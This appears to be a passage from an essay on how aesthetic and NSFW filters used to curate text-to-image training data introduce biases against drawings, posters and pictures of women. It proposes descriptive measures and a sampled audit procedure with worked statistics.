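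For aesthetics, *ArtiMuse* (2025) introduces a model with 8 billion parameters that can also explain its scores in words. It resizes the whole image to 448 by 448 pixels, so it keeps the edges that CLIP's usual square crop cuts off. But the paper lists AVA among its data for score prediction, so the model probably still reflects some of the same contest photographers' taste and is still biased towards black-and-white photographs.

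Replacing only the encoder can leave much of the bias in place. The SigLIP 2 filter in *WaiT for the Signal* compares images with three descriptions of an attractive picture. Two mention a photograph, which probably disadvantages drawings. The paper's watermark filter treats "a photo with text overlay" as a sign of a watermark, so it may also remove posters and book covers.

A developer can save computing time by running a small head on every image and using a large model to check only the images it flags. DataComp's retrained NSFW head flagged 14.4% of random web images at a threshold of 0.1, so the large model would process 144 million images out of a billion. At 0.17 seconds each, that takes about 280 days on one GPU instead of more than five years. The second check can restore harmless pictures of women that the head flagged, but it can't catch unsafe pictures that the head passed.

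### Describing images instead of grading them

Taylor and colleagues argue that any attempt to express beauty in a single number will be deeply flawed, and that developers should instead use measures that describe an image, such as how photorealistic it is. Developers would then have to say that they kept "photorealistic" pictures rather than "high-quality" ones. AVA already has some descriptive categories, since Murray and colleagues used its contests to identify 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure.

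Descriptive measures also need testing. Calling V2 a measure of photorealism, for example, would replace one misleading name with another, because many paintings also score highly on it.

Even with separate scores for different qualities, a developer must still decide which images to drop. *Intern Lumina U2* describes a judge that separately scores aesthetics, image quality, structural richness and how well a picture follows its prompt. Its developers still had to choose cutoffs, including one for aesthetics. *Position* (2025), which argues that aligning generators with a universal standard of beauty narrows artistic expression, uses a dataset that labels lighting, colour and detail separately, but the dataset also comes with a linear regression that combines the labels into an overall score.

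Separate measures do make the decision visible, however, because anyone can inspect the weights or cutoffs and change them. They also make some losses predictable. Liang and colleagues calculate entropy as

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of pixels with grey level k. A picture with only black and white pixels can't exceed 1 bit, and an ink drawing that is 10% black has 0.47. The filter that gave their best results required at least 2 bits, so it would remove every such drawing, though scanned ones may pass because they contain some intermediate greys. A developer who wants ink drawings can work this out in advance and make an exception for them. With V2, it would take an audit to discover the same problem.

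Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will want to make this change. A company that admits different generators suit different purposes can't easily claim to have the best one.

### A check before filtering

Each of these remedies can introduce a new bias, so developers should test a filter on a sample of the images it will process. A sample of 2,000 is enough for a useful test, and one person can label it in under six hours at ten seconds per image.

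A developer who wants to know whether an NSFW filter treats women and men differently can draw candidate images at random until there are 1,000 harmless pictures of each. Searching for them with CLIP would be quicker, but would favour pictures that CLIP scores as typical. The people labelling the images shouldn't see the filter's scores. Because people often disagree about what is unsafe, it helps to have two people label each image independently and a third settle disagreements, as Qu and colleagues did.

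If 820 of the pictures of women and 900 of the pictures of men pass at the intended threshold, the keep rates are 82% and 90%. The margin of error for the difference, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) = 0.03

so the gap is 8 percentage points, give or take 3. Smaller groups need their own samples. If a group makes up 2% of a random sample of 2,000, it has only 40 images, and the margin for a keep rate of 82% is about 12 points. Margins are also wider if many of the images come from the same website, and they don't cover labelling mistakes.

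Strict aesthetic thresholds need a different design. V2 scores only 0.51% of LAION's English pairs at 6 or higher, so about 10 images from a random 2,000 would pass. Scoring is cheap, however, so the developer can score the whole collection first, then label 1,000 random images from the collection and 1,000 from those that pass. For any group,

group's keep rate / average keep rate = share of passing images / share of all images

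If drawings make up 12% of the first sample and 6% of the second, their keep rate is half the average. With samples of this size, the true ratio probably lies between 0.37 and 0.67, so the filter clearly keeps drawings at a below-average rate.

The developer should also look at images close to the threshold, for example 100 just above it and 100 just below. If the two sets look equally good but one contains far more drawings, the filter is selecting by medium instead of quality. A handful of examples isn't enough. *WeLM-Image* shows four images from each of four score ranges, but a kind of picture that makes up 10% of a range has a 66% chance of being missing from four random examples.

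Writing down in advance what the filter must not remove also helps. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* shows ten images from each of ten score ranges and concludes that the scores generally agree with human perception. It also notes that many low-scoring pictures contain a lot of text and little colour. A developer whose generator has to draw posters or diagrams would therefore have a reason to lower the threshold.

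Finally, the developer should publish the encoder, the version of the classifier head, the threshold, and the share of images kept, both overall and for each group. The shares should be reported for each filter and for all the filters combined. If these figures were available for Stable Diffusion 2.0, no one would have to estimate from other collections how many pictures of people its safety filter removed.
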